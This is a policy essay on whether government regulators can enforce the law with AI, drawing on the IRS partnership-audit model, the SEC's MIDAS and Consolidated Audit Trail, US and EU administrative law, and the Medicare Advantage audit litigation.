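A search warrant lets officers arrive without notice and collect evidence themselves, so the firm can't choose what they see. But they normally have to convince a judge beforehand that they are likely to find evidence of an offence, so a warrant is of little use to an agency that suspects nothing yet. Records held elsewhere can also be out of reach. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that when Quebec's tax investigators raided Uber's Montreal office with a warrant in 2015, staff at the company's headquarters remotely logged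 off every computer in the building, and the investigators left without the records they had come for.

Penalties for false statements make a firm's own answers more reliable. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that gives the Commission misleading information risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's main rules. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty to emissions fraud in 2017, it also pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice because employees had deleted thousands of documents.

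But these penalties deter only if somebody is likely to discover the lie. In 2014, when the Commission was reviewing Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp, Facebook said it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission learned otherwise after WhatsApp announced in 2016 that it might link the accounts. It fined Facebook €110 million, less than 1 percent of the purchase price.

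The European Commission's current case against Meta combines evidence the company was compelled to provide with evidence from outside it. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It drew on Meta's replies to its information requests, publicly available evidence and complaints passed on by Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. It found that millions of deceptive ads had appeared billions of times in the EU, and that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Japanese officials who relied on the Ad Library could not see the problem as fully.

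The Commission took more than two and a half years to reach these preliminary findings. Meta can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. It "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million scam ads in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, or more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue.

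The Commission has also tried to secure evidence that does not depend on Meta's answers. EU law requires large platforms to give researchers access to their public data, and the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) concluded that neither company was giving adequate access. With that data, outside researchers could check Meta's claims about scam ads much as the West Virginia team checked Volkswagen's emissions. But they would still need Meta to supply the data, while the West Virginia team could test any car it could get hold of.

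## What happened when tax and securities regulators acquired better tools

Tax and securities regulators can get evidence more easily than most regulators because the law requires firms to routinely send them huge numbers of records. In the United States, both have spent years acquiring better tools to analyse those records. Their experience shows how much an agency can achieve with better analysis when its staff, money and legal deadlines stay the same or get worse. It does not test tool parity, because neither had anything like a frontier model.

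### Why large partnerships are hard to audit

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has particular trouble with large partnerships. A partnership usually pays no income tax itself. It divides its profits and losses among its partners, who report their shares on their own tax returns. But a partner can be another partnership, which divides its share among its own partners, and so on through many tiers.

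Suppose a partnership claims a loss of $100 million and has ten partners, each of which is a partnership with ten partners of its own. If the pattern continues for three tiers, 1,000 taxpayers each receive $100,000 of the loss. An examiner checking whether all of them were entitled to use it would have to trace the loss along 1,000 paths.

Real partnership structures can have many more tiers. In 2002, only 36 large partnerships had 20 or more, according to *Tax Enforcement* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. By 2019, more than 6,000 did, nearly a third of all partnerships with at least 100 partners and $100 million in assets. Some structures also loop, so part of a partnership's income passes through other partnerships and returns to it, possibly in a different tax year.

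As these structures spread, the IRS audited fewer of them. The number of partnerships with at least $10 million in assets rose from 140,577 in tax year 2011 to 334,686 in tax year 2023, while their audit rate fell from 2.7 percent to less than 0.1 percent, according to *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), a report by the agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. The number of audits fell from about 3,800 to fewer than 335, although the 2023 figure may rise if the IRS opens more audits of that year's returns. The Hill's *IRS gears up to go after ‘complex partnerships’* noted that by 2019 the audit rate for the largest partnerships was slightly below the rate for people earning $25,000 or less.

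### How an AI model helped choose 82 partnerships

In 2021 the IRS set up a programme to audit the largest partnerships, with an AI model to help choose which ones to audit. The model compares each return with the others and looks for anomalies, such as unusually high expenses. Tax specialists also told the developers which kinds of transaction were risky and how much weight to give each one. The IRS first used the model in April 2023, on returns for tax year 2021.

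| Stage of selection | Returns |
|---|---|
| Analysed by the model | 282,884 |
| Identified as among the largest partnerships | 1,617 |
| Chosen for human review | 150 |
| Selected for audit | 78 |
| Selected after adding related partnerships | 82 |

The 82 partnerships averaged more than $10 billion in assets. The IRS ran the model only once, so it missed another 2,204 qualifying returns that arrived after February 2023. A partnership whose financial year ended at an unusual time could avoid this check by filing on its normal schedule. Running the model again would presumably have cost little, but the IRS told TIGTA that it lacked the staff to review a second batch and leave examiners enough time. The IRS has since agreed to run the model several times a year.

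By the end of 2025, the IRS had closed 36 of the 82 cases. In 33 of them, or 92 percent, examiners made no correction to the return. The IRS closed the other three either with an adjustment or without an examination. Another 43 audits were still in progress, and three returns had no examiner yet.

### What the 92 percent figure means

The no-change rate is the share of completed audits that end without any correction. A rate of 92 percent looks bad for the model, but the final rate will probably be lower because audits that find problems take longer. The examiner has to document the problem, calculate the adjustment and perhaps argue about it with the partnership's lawyers. IRS managers said that no-change audits tend to close sooner, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). They gave GAO a similar explanation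 for disappointing early results from audits of people with incomes of at least $10 million.

If all 46 remaining cases led to an adjustment, the final no-change rate would be 40 percent. If none did, it would be 96 percent. The most useful comparison is the no-change rate of almost 81 percent for the large partnership audits GAO studied for tax years 2010 to 2018. To do better than that, the programme needs adjustments in at least 13 of the remaining 46 cases, or 28 percent. So far, at most three of 36 cases have led to one, so the model would have to do much better in the slow cases than in the quick ones. That is possible, but the early results give no reason to think the model has solved the problem.

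A no-change result also doesn't prove that a partnership obeyed the law. GAO points out that the examiners may have run out of time. The IRS normally has three years after a partnership files its return to finish an audit and correct the tax. For large partnerships, the average time from filing to the end of the audit was 1,090 days, five days short of three years. The IRS does not record how often it closes a case because of the deadline. A model could therefore pick the right partnerships and still appear to fail because examiners couldn't work through the accounts in time.

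The IRS could separate these explanations by giving the same examiners some partnerships chosen by the model and some chosen at random, without telling them which were which. The model would be useless if examiners found violations equally often in both groups, but useful, even with a high no-change rate, if they found them three times as often in the model's group. The IRS told GAO that random samples would have been very costly when it was developing its models. Its specialists later reviewed 51 randomly chosen returns that the model had rated as free of risk, along with 170 that it had flagged, but reading a return is far less thorough than auditing the partnership.

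The no-change rate also ignores how much money an audit recovers. Ten audits that each recover $1 million have a no-change rate of zero. If only one of the ten recovers anything, the rate is 90 percent, even if that audit recovers $50 million. The IRS tested a different model for choosing which individual taxpayers to audit and found that it would bring in more tax per hour of work but also produce more no-change audits. Using it might help the Treasury but harm honest taxpayers who have to go through an audit.

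It is unclear whether partnership audits offer the same bargain. TIGTA cites a study that the IRS took part in, which put the return on audits of complex partnerships at $20 for every dollar spent. But GAO found that when audits of large partnerships changed a tax return, they reduced the partnership's reported income by an average of $264,000. This makes the $20 figure hard to rely on, though it does not mean the audits lost money, because changes to a partnership's income can affect its partners' taxes in different ways.

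### What was wrong with the model, and what was not

Some of the programme's problems came from the model itself. GAO criticised both this model and an earlier one, introduced in 2018, because the IRS had tested them mainly on returns the models had already flagged as risky. Such tests could show whether specialists agreed that the flagged returns were risky, but not which kinds of violation the models were missing. The IRS had also relied on the specialists' assumptions about which features of a return indicate a violation, without checking those assumptions against past audit results.

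One of those assumptions, that partnerships breaking the rules would differ from their peers, may have been backwards. To support using this assumption in the 2018 model, the IRS cited research on how firms influence one another. But as GAO noted, that research suggests partnerships copy peers who have cut their taxes by breaking the rules. If 90 of 100 similar investment funds adopt the same unlawful scheme, the ten honest ones become the outliers. The newer model also looks for outliers, although the specialists' list of risky transactions might catch some schemes that have become common.

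The IRS has been slow to find out how well its models work. In 2025 TIGTA found that the IRS could not readily show whether the models were better than the methods they replaced. As of February 2026, according to GAO, the IRS was still assembling the data it needed to evaluate the partnership model, which it hoped to update by the end of September.

A better model could fix these faults, but it would not have helped with another IRS project, which needed no sophisticated model. In October 2023 the agency wrote to 483 large partnerships whose balance sheets contained unexplained discrepancies. It received no reply from 163 and rejected the replies of another 182 as inadequate. The IRS did not audit any of these 345 partnerships, 71 percent of those it contacted, over the discrepancies.

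The IRS was short of time and staff. Two specialists were supposed to review each reply at the same time, but because of the shortage one had to wait for the other to finish. The IRS also usually avoids starting an audit with less than a year left before the three-year deadline, so it would normally have had to start auditing a return filed in March 2022 by March 2024. In April 2024 the IRS gave up on auditing any of the 483 because it needed its staff for higher-priority work, including the 82 audits. TIGTA objected that this was unfair to the partnerships that had spent time and money on a proper reply.

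The IRS had expected far more money by then. In 2022 Congress gave it $79.4 billion in extra funding through 2031, including $45.6 billion for enforcement. The agency planned to raise the audit rate for partnerships with at least $10 million in assets to 1 percent by tax year 2026, which would have meant about 4,700 audits. But Congress took most of the money back in four steps between 2023 and 2026. It withdrew $41.8 billion of the enforcement funding, leaving less than $4 billion.

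The IRS then lost many of the people who did the work. The unit responsible for partnerships had 1,079 employees in January 2025 and lost more than a fifth of them by the end of the year. Nearly half of those who left were revenue agents, who carry out audits. The research division lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The team that oversees the agency's use of AI lost more than three quarters of its staff, and a hiring freeze kept the IRS from replacing them.

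These losses can make the model less accurate as well as leave its findings unused. A model needs past audit results to improve its selections, and fewer auditors produce fewer results. The 36 cases closed by the end of 2025 included at most three adjustments, far too few to train a model to recognize violations. One IRS official told GAO that the agency might never deploy another of its models for choosing returns because it might have nobody to audit them.

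This is evidence that better detection isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence against giving the IRS much more capable AI. The partnership model only helped the IRS choose where to look. AI agents could also trace the tiers, read the contracts and draft the questions for the partnership. Examiners used to spend an average of 345 hours on each large partnership audit. At that rate, the 4,700 audits the IRS wanted would occupy about 900 people full-time for a year. If AI did four fifths of the work, 180 people would be enough. The IRS could manage that even after its losses, if it still had people who could install the AI and check its work.

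### The Flash Crash and MIDAS

Trading had become too fast for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to follow. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At the worst point of this "Flash Crash", about $1 trillion of market value had disappeared. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission took until 30 September to publish an explanation.

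After the flash crash of May 2010, US regulators had to piece events together from records that exchanges and brokers kept in different forms. The SEC has described this process as cumbersome, slow and prone to error. The regulators concluded that a large automated sale of stock index futures had set off the crash. Their report did not mention Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London. Five years later, US authorities charged him with manipulating the same futures market on the day of the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders.

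The SEC was trying to understand high-frequency trading, and it bought its first new tool from a firm in that industry, Tradeworx, which adapted its own trading technology for the agency. The resulting system, MIDAS, came into use in January 2013. It collects about a billion records a day from the data feeds that exchanges sell to traders, each timed to a millionth of a second.

With MIDAS, the SEC had tools unusually close to those of the firms it regulated. It used a trading firm's own technology and could see the market much as the fastest traders did. Its staff could study thousands of stocks over several months of trading without first spending weeks collecting the data. The SEC got the system working in less than three years, partly because it could buy the data feeds like any other customer and did not have to make firms produce new records.

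But traders' data feeds were not enough for a regulator, because they do not identify the customer behind each order. An investigator needs that information to bring a case, even though a trader can make money without it. MIDAS might show that 10,000 orders had been placed and cancelled in a few seconds, but not whether they came from one trader or fifty.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, was meant to fill this gap. The database tracks every order for US shares and options from when it is placed until it is executed or cancelled, and links a customer's orders at different brokers. This helps investigators find spoofing, in which a trader places orders and then cancels them to mislead others about supply or demand. The SEC's older system for requesting brokers' records covers only completed trades, so it leaves out the cancelled orders.

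The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) less than three weeks after the Flash Crash, but the system took 14 years to complete. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the agency adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan for carrying it out in 2016, and the exchanges reported that the system was fully working in July 2024. The exchanges first hired an affiliate of Tradeworx to build it, then replaced that affiliate in 2019 after missed deadlines. Even the finished database would not be enough to fully explain another Flash Crash, because it does not cover futures.

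The CAT also cost far more than the SEC had expected. In 2016 the agency estimated that running it would cost $55.8 million a year, but the original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. Much of the increase came from growth in trading. The 2016 plan was for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT received 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times as many. The total cost rose even though each record cost less than half as much as the original estimates implied. By trading more, firms that trade automatically can make a regulator's work much more expensive, even if they don't intend to.

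Citadel Securities, one of the largest US trading firms, and a trade group challenged the SEC's 2023 plan for sharing the costs of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck the plan down. The judges found that the SEC had not explained why exchanges could pass all their costs on to brokers, and that it had relied on the outdated 2016 estimates, according to InvestmentNews' *Court strikes down SEC CAT funding plan, puts broker-dealer costs under fire*. The firms' complaint about the estimates was fair, though they clearly had an interest in paying less.

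The ruling left the CAT database in place. *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending* (Corso, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the SEC refused to make the database's operators immediately stop spending money collected under the old plan. In March the SEC approved a temporary plan that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange and the brokers for the buyer and seller, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The trade group challenged that plan too. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes whether the SEC had the authority to require the CAT at all.

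Critics also objected to the government keeping a record of what millions of people buy and sell. The SEC gradually removed personal details from the database, and in January 2026 it ended the requirement to collect customer information. Investigators can still use a code to follow one customer's trades, but they have to ask the broker for the customer's name. Removing the personal details protects investors if hackers break in, and it probably hinders investigators less than losing the link between a customer's orders would have.

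In April 2026 the SEC began a full review of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), including whether to abolish it, according to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. In November the agency proposed to keep the CAT but take it over from the exchanges. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that the SEC would fund the CAT with money from Congress and cut the CAT's annual operating costs by more than $100 million. The trade group that had sued over the funding welcomed the plan, as did SIFMA (2026), the main association of US securities firms. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

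### What the better tools changed

The SEC gained more from its tools than the IRS did from its partnership model. SEC staff can now see how an order moved through the market without assembling the record from dozens of sources, a task that was the main obstacle after the Flash Crash. They still have to prove a spoofer's intentions, since a trader may cancel an order for honest reasons. The IRS could compare nearly 283,000 returns with its model, but it had the staff to audit only a tiny fraction of them.

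The IRS got a clearer benefit from a less ambitious tool. The agency automated the job of choosing which items on individual tax returns examiners should review, and moved the 14 people who had done this by hand to auditing. It estimated that their audits could bring in about $26 million a year in additional tax. That is a small sum for the IRS, but the tool increased the number of auditors instead of adding to their workload.

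Neither agency could protect its tools from decisions made outside the agency. The IRS lost much of the money and staff it needed to act on its model's findings, and a court struck down the SEC's plan for funding the Consolidated Audit Trail. If Congress paid for the audit trail, firms would have no fees to challenge, but Congress could cut the budget, as it did with the IRS.

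## What administrative law requires of an agency that enforces with AI

The fourth premise is that a regulator can turn its findings into lawful sanctions. A court struck down the SEC's plan for funding the audit trail partly because the agency had not explained its reasoning. A firm does not have to give such an explanation before it changes how it trades. Agencies have many such duties, most of which apply whether or not the agency uses AI.

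The SEC already uses machine learning to pick out suspicious filings, as Karanicolas (2024) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*. Suppose its AI reads a listed company's accounts and flags signs that the company has invented some of its sales. To punish the company, the SEC has to obtain its records, decide to bring a case, give the company a chance to answer, show that the law forbids what the company is accused of, and usually convince a jury that the company did it.

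### Obtaining the records

The SEC's AI can read anything a company has published, but the agency needs a subpoena to get the invoices and emails that the company's own AI can already read. Under a test the Supreme Court set in 1950 in *United States v. Morton Salt*, the subpoena must be within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry. The agency doesn't need evidence of a violation, because it may investigate just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. A warning from an AI is therefore more than enough at this stage, even if nobody can explain it.

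In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant to enter a company's premises if the owner refuses to let them in. However, a judge can grant one without specific evidence against the firm if the agency chose that firm under a neutral plan. An AI's selection might qualify, but the agency would have to describe the plan to the judge, which could be difficult if nobody knew why the model had picked that firm.

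Agencies also face limits on personal data that firms may not. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a week or more of somebody's past movements from a phone company. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) recounts that, at about that time, the big US phone companies were selling intermediaries access to their customers' locations. The companies did not need a judge's permission to start doing this, though they later got into trouble for it.

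A 1988 law already limits how agencies can act on one kind of automated finding. If a computer match between two databases suggests that someone should not be receiving a federal benefit, the agency generally has to check the information independently, tell the person what it found, and allow time to contest it before stopping the payments. The law protects individuals, so a company could not rely on it.

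### Choosing whom to pursue

Courts leave agencies largely free to choose their targets. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that an oil company could not challenge the Federal Trade Commission's decision to bring a case against it until the case was over. Five years later it held that courts should usually not review an agency's decision not to pursue a violation. The SEC can therefore have an AI rank thousands of companies by how suspicious they look without justifying the ranking to any of them. Agencies have so far used AI mostly to choose targets, as the IRS did with large partnerships.

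A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires agencies that use high-impact AI to test it beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. A human must be able to intervene, and people affected by the AI must have a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the AI, though an agency's own chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that agencies classed 445 of the AI uses they reported for 2025, about one in eight, as high-impact.

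It is debatable whether the White House memorandum's requirements would apply to the SEC's fraud detector, since its output would have to be a principal basis for a serious decision. An AI that only suggests which accounts to read probably would not qualify, but one whose score decides which companies receive a subpoena might, even if an official signs it. The agency makes this judgment itself, and a company generally cannot sue an agency for ignoring the memorandum.

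The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, commissioned Karanicolas's report and adopted nonbinding recommendations on algorithmic enforcement tools in December 2024. The report does not necessarily reflect the Conference's views. In it, Karanicolas doubts that human review is an adequate safeguard, because it is not always meaningful. For example, review adds very little if the official has two minutes per case and always agrees with the AI.

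He also thinks risk assessments work better for predictable, measurable harms across a population than for harm to one person. A system that wrongly accuses one firm in a thousand may easily pass an assessment despite the harm to that firm.

His report favours publishing how enforcement tools work unless disclosure would clearly harm enforcement and the harm outweighs the public interest. This balance is difficult for a regulator facing firms with equally capable AI. If the SEC published the signs its model looks for, a company could have its own AI remove them from the accounts. Publishing the model's error rates would reveal much less about how to evade detection.

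### Giving reasons and a hearing

Once the SEC proposes to punish the company, the law becomes much stricter. An agency must give reasons for its decision and base them on a record that a court can examine. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the court considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot defend the decision with new ones later. If the agency's only reason was that a model put the chance of fraud at 97 percent, the court would have little to review. A manager who follows an AI's advice on how to structure a deal usually doesn't have to give a reason.

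The company also has a constitutional right to due process, which generally means notice of the case against it and a fair chance to respond. To decide how much process is due, courts apply the *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) test, weighing what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, how much another safeguard would help, and how much it would burden the government.

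Courts do not put numbers on this test, but an example with numbers helps show how AI might change the result. Suppose a wrongful penalty costs a firm $1 million, and a fuller hearing would catch half of all mistakes. If the agency is wrong in one case in ten, the hearing prevents an average loss of $50,000 per case. If better AI reduces the error rate to one in a hundred, the hearing prevents an average loss of only $5,000. A more accurate AI therefore weakens the argument for a fuller hearing, provided the agency can show that the AI is more accurate.

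Teachers in Houston won an early ruling on this problem in 2017. Their school district used a private company's algorithm to estimate how much each teacher improved pupils' test results, and teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. The company treated the algorithm as a trade secret, so teachers could not check their scores. A federal judge refused to dismiss their due process claim, and the district then agreed not to fire teachers based on scores they could not verify.

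An agency can avoid much of this difficulty by using AI to find evidence instead of treating its output as evidence. If the SEC's AI leads investigators to an email in which a manager orders staff to invent a sale, the email proves the fraud, and the company gains little by attacking the model. If the only evidence is that the accounts look statistically odd, the company can reasonably demand to know how the model works and how often it is wrong. In 2025 a committee of the federal judiciary published a draft rule that would hold machine-generated evidence of this kind to the standard for expert witnesses.

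### Deciding what the law means

From 1984 to 2024, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as Chevron deference, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still find an agency's view persuasive, and they must respect any discretion that Congress has clearly given it.

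Research from before the ruling gives an idea of what agencies lost. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker examined more than 1,500 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. The agency's view prevailed 77 percent of the time when judges applied Chevron deference and 39 percent when they gave no deference. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between the cases, since judges may have been more willing to defer when the agency already had a good argument.

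*Loper Bright* hardly matters to the SEC's case, because inventing sales is fraud on any reading of the law. It matters much more if a firm uses AI to search for arrangements that the legislature did not foresee, and finds, say, 20 of them. Before the decision, the regulator could issue a rule against all 20 and expect the courts to uphold any reasonable reading of the statute. Now it has to show each time that its reading is the best one. The regulator's AI can help write the argument, but so can the firm's, and the firm profits if the courts allow even a few of the 20.

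### Deciding the penalty

Until 2024, the SEC could have fined the company after a hearing before one of the agency's own judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the agency cannot do this for securities fraud, because the Constitution guarantees a jury trial in cases that resemble traditional lawsuits. The Court gave the most weight to the penalty, which was meant to punish. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the decision could cast doubt on more than 200 statutes that let dozens of agencies impose penalties.

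The decision does not protect everyone equally. The Court has long recognised exceptions for "public rights", which the Congressional Research Service says include tax collection, immigration and public benefits. A person accused of cheating a benefits office may therefore have no right to a jury, even though a company that the SEC accuses of defrauding investors can insist on one.

In June 2026 the Court clarified the scope of *Jarkesy*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered four phone companies to pay a total of about $196 million for failing to protect their customers' location data. The companies, including AT&T, whose share was $57 million, paid and then challenged the orders. The Court held, eight to one, that the FCC could issue the orders without a jury because they were not binding.

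The FCC cannot itself collect a fine from a company that refuses to pay. It has to refer the case to the Justice Department, which has five years to sue and must then prove the violation to a jury that gives no weight to the FCC's factual findings. Until the government wins, the company owes no interest, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings.

At least eleven other federal statutes have similar procedures, according to one submission to the Court, and they may now be safe. But the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* points out that the Court relied partly on the explicit right to a jury in the FCC's statute. An agency whose statute lets it collect penalties without a jury trial has less reason for confidence.

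The ruling could make AI-assisted enforcement less effective than it looks. Suppose AI lets an agency issue 1,000 orders a year instead of 100, but the Justice Department can still take only 20 a year to trial. If every company refused to pay, the chance of a trial would fall from 20 percent to 2 percent. For an order as large as AT&T's, the expected payment would fall from $11.4 million to $1.1 million, even if the government won every case.

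Many companies would still pay. The Congressional Research Service expects more of them to refuse, but notes that trials are expensive and that an unresolved penalty can damage a company's reputation. AI could help the Justice Department prepare more cases, but it could do little about the number of judges and juries.

### Europe's protections for people and for firms

Anyone facing a penalty from an EU body has the right to see the file, respond to it and receive reasons for the decision. Companies have these rights too, which is why Meta can now read and answer the European Commission's case against it. But Europe's more specific rules on automated decisions mostly protect individuals.

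EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. National law can permit such decisions with safeguards, as Germany's does for routine tax assessments. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the rule may still cover a decision made by an official who nearly always follows an AI's risk score. In 2025 the court added that people have a right to a meaningful explanation of how such a system used their data. A company that wants to keep its algorithm secret cannot simply refuse to explain, but it can ask a court or regulator to weigh its interest in secrecy.

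The best-known European judgment on automated enforcement concerns SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records on matters such as tax, benefits, housing and work to identify people who might be committing fraud. The authorities had used it only in poorer neighbourhoods. The system listed people worth investigating but did not itself punish anyone.

In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, and it did not automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The court therefore could not check whether the system discriminated, and the people it flagged could not defend themselves. The government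 did not appeal.

The Dutch government had argued that publishing the model would help fraudsters avoid detection. This concern was reasonable, and would be more serious with a company whose AI was as good as the government's. A possible compromise is to let judges or an independent body examine the model in confidence. *SyRI* still puts a heavier burden on European agencies than American agencies face at the selection stage, where US courts barely intervene. A company would have had a much weaker privacy claim than the households in that case.

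The AI Act also distinguishes between people and firms. It treats AI that decides on public benefits and several police uses of AI as high-risk. Public authorities that use such systems must assign competent people to oversee them, keep logs, register the system and assess its effects on fundamental rights. Most of these duties were originally set to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

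The EU AI Act bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person. According to its preamble, the ban does not cover tools that look for fraud by companies in suspicious transactions, and AI that tax and customs authorities use in administrative proceedings is not classed as high-risk police AI. The Act therefore gives regulators more freedom to use AI on large companies than on people who receive benefits.

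### The Medicare Advantage audits

An American attempt to expand audits of health insurers shows that an agency can have the technology, staff and political will and still fail on procedure. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide federal health coverage to older and disabled Americans. The government pays insurers more for sicker members, so an insurer can earn more by recording illnesses that its members do not have. Auditors check a sample of diagnoses against medical records.

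In May 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, announced that it would expand these audits from about 60 contracts a year to all of the roughly 550 eligible contracts. It planned to use new technology to flag unsupported diagnoses and to increase the number of medical coders who confirm them from 40 to about 2,000. The law firm Mintz (2025) called the timetable aggressive, since CMS meant to finish several years of overdue audits by early 2026.

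The plan depended on a 2023 CMS rule that let the agency estimate the overpayment for everyone on a contract by checking a sample of members, a method called extrapolation. Suppose a contract has 50,000 members, and auditors find an average overpayment of $300 in a sample of 200. If individual overpayments have a standard deviation of $1,500, the agency can be 95 percent confident that the true average is at least about $125. The table shows how much the agency could reclaim.

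| Amount reclaimed | One contract | 550 such contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the sample only | $60,000 | $33 million |
| Cautious extrapolation, at $125 a member | $6.3 million | $3.5 billion |
| Full extrapolation, at $300 a member | $15 million | $8.25 billion |

The figures are invented, but the first and last rows differ by a factor equal to the number of members divided by the sample size. Without extrapolation, even a perfect audit of every contract would hardly affect the insurers' profits.

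The 2023 rule also dropped an allowance for errors in the data that the government uses to set its payments. Suppose 100 patients in traditional Medicare have a record of some illness, but only 90 have it, and each of those 90 costs an extra $10,000. The government then calculates an average extra cost of $9,000 per recorded patient. An insurer with 100 recorded patients, 90 of whom have the illness, receives an extra $900,000, which equals their extra costs. If auditors take back $90,000 for the ten wrong records, the insurer is left $90,000 short of those costs. Insurers called for an adjustment to prevent this.

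CMS proposed dropping the adjustment in 2018, citing a study suggesting that these errors did not lead to underpayment. The final rule relied instead on a legal argument that the requirement for equivalent payments did not apply to audits. The insurer Humana sued, and in September 2025 Judge Reed O'Connor of Texas struck down the entire rule, holding that the public had lost its chance to comment on the new argument. According to Health Law Advisor's *Texas Court Strikes Down CMS's RADV Rule*, he considered this especially serious because the rule applied retroactively to 2018.

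After the ruling, audits already under way had to proceed without extrapolation and with the adjustment, according to Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results*. CMS could still collect the overpayments found in each sample, though Mintz questioned whether such audits would be worth their cost. The ruling did not concern the new technology or, as Milliman's *Federal court vacates 2023 CMS final rule on RADV audits* (2025) emphasises, address whether the rule itself was sound.

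The government appealed in November 2025. In its *Defendants' Opening Brief* (2026), it argues that a final rule need only be a logical outgrowth of the proposal, and that the proposal gave enough notice. Insurers certainly knew that CMS wanted to drop the adjustment. America's Health Insurance Plans replies in its *Amicus Brief* (2026) that nobody could comment on the decision to reject the adjustment on legal grounds. This complaint is also fair, because an insurer whose comments attacked the study would have been answering an argument CMS no longer needed. The main briefs were filed by the end of May 2026, according to Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al*.

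On 16 November 2026 CMS proposed new changes to the audits as part of a larger package against health fraud. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. CMS estimated that the changes could bring in an average of about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). It had expected just $4.7 billion through 2032 from the 2023 rule, as RISE Health's *Federal judge vacates 2023 RADV final rule* reports. CMS expects the whole package to save $90 billion over a decade, according to Vaidya's *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (2026).

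A new comment period could fix the fault Judge O'Connor found, if CMS explains its legal reasoning this time. But eight years after its first proposal, the agency is still consulting on how to run the audits. Meanwhile, ordinary audits have kept finding overpayments. In September 2026, the health department's inspector general reported almost $180 million in overpayments over two years at just two plans, one run by Humana and one by UnitedHealthcare (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*).

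More capable AI might let CMS manage without extrapolation. If a coder needs an hour to check one member's records, checking all 27.5 million members on 550 contracts would take more than 15,000 coders a full year. If AI cut that to eight minutes per member, 2,000 coders could do it in the same time. CMS could then demand repayment for errors it had found. But it would first need the legal power to collect that many medical records, and insurers would probably challenge that too.

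### Caputo's case for a new settlement

Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks episodes like this have a long history. He argues that governments need experts to manage complicated technology, but that relying on expertise makes government decisions hard for courts, legislatures and the public to follow. Since 1887, American law has dealt with this mainly by adding procedure. Judges who cannot tell whether an agency is right about air pollution can at least check whether it kept a record, answered comments and gave reasons.

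Each new requirement made individual decisions easier to review, but together the requirements made government slow and hard to understand. For example, he notes that a recent revision of one number, the US limit on fine particles in the air, took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation, although the law requires only a "concise general statement". He reads *Loper Bright*, *Jarkesy* and a June 2026 ruling on the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies as attempts to make government simple enough to oversee. He thinks the Court is right about the problem, but that its remedy weakens agencies just when they need to be more capable.

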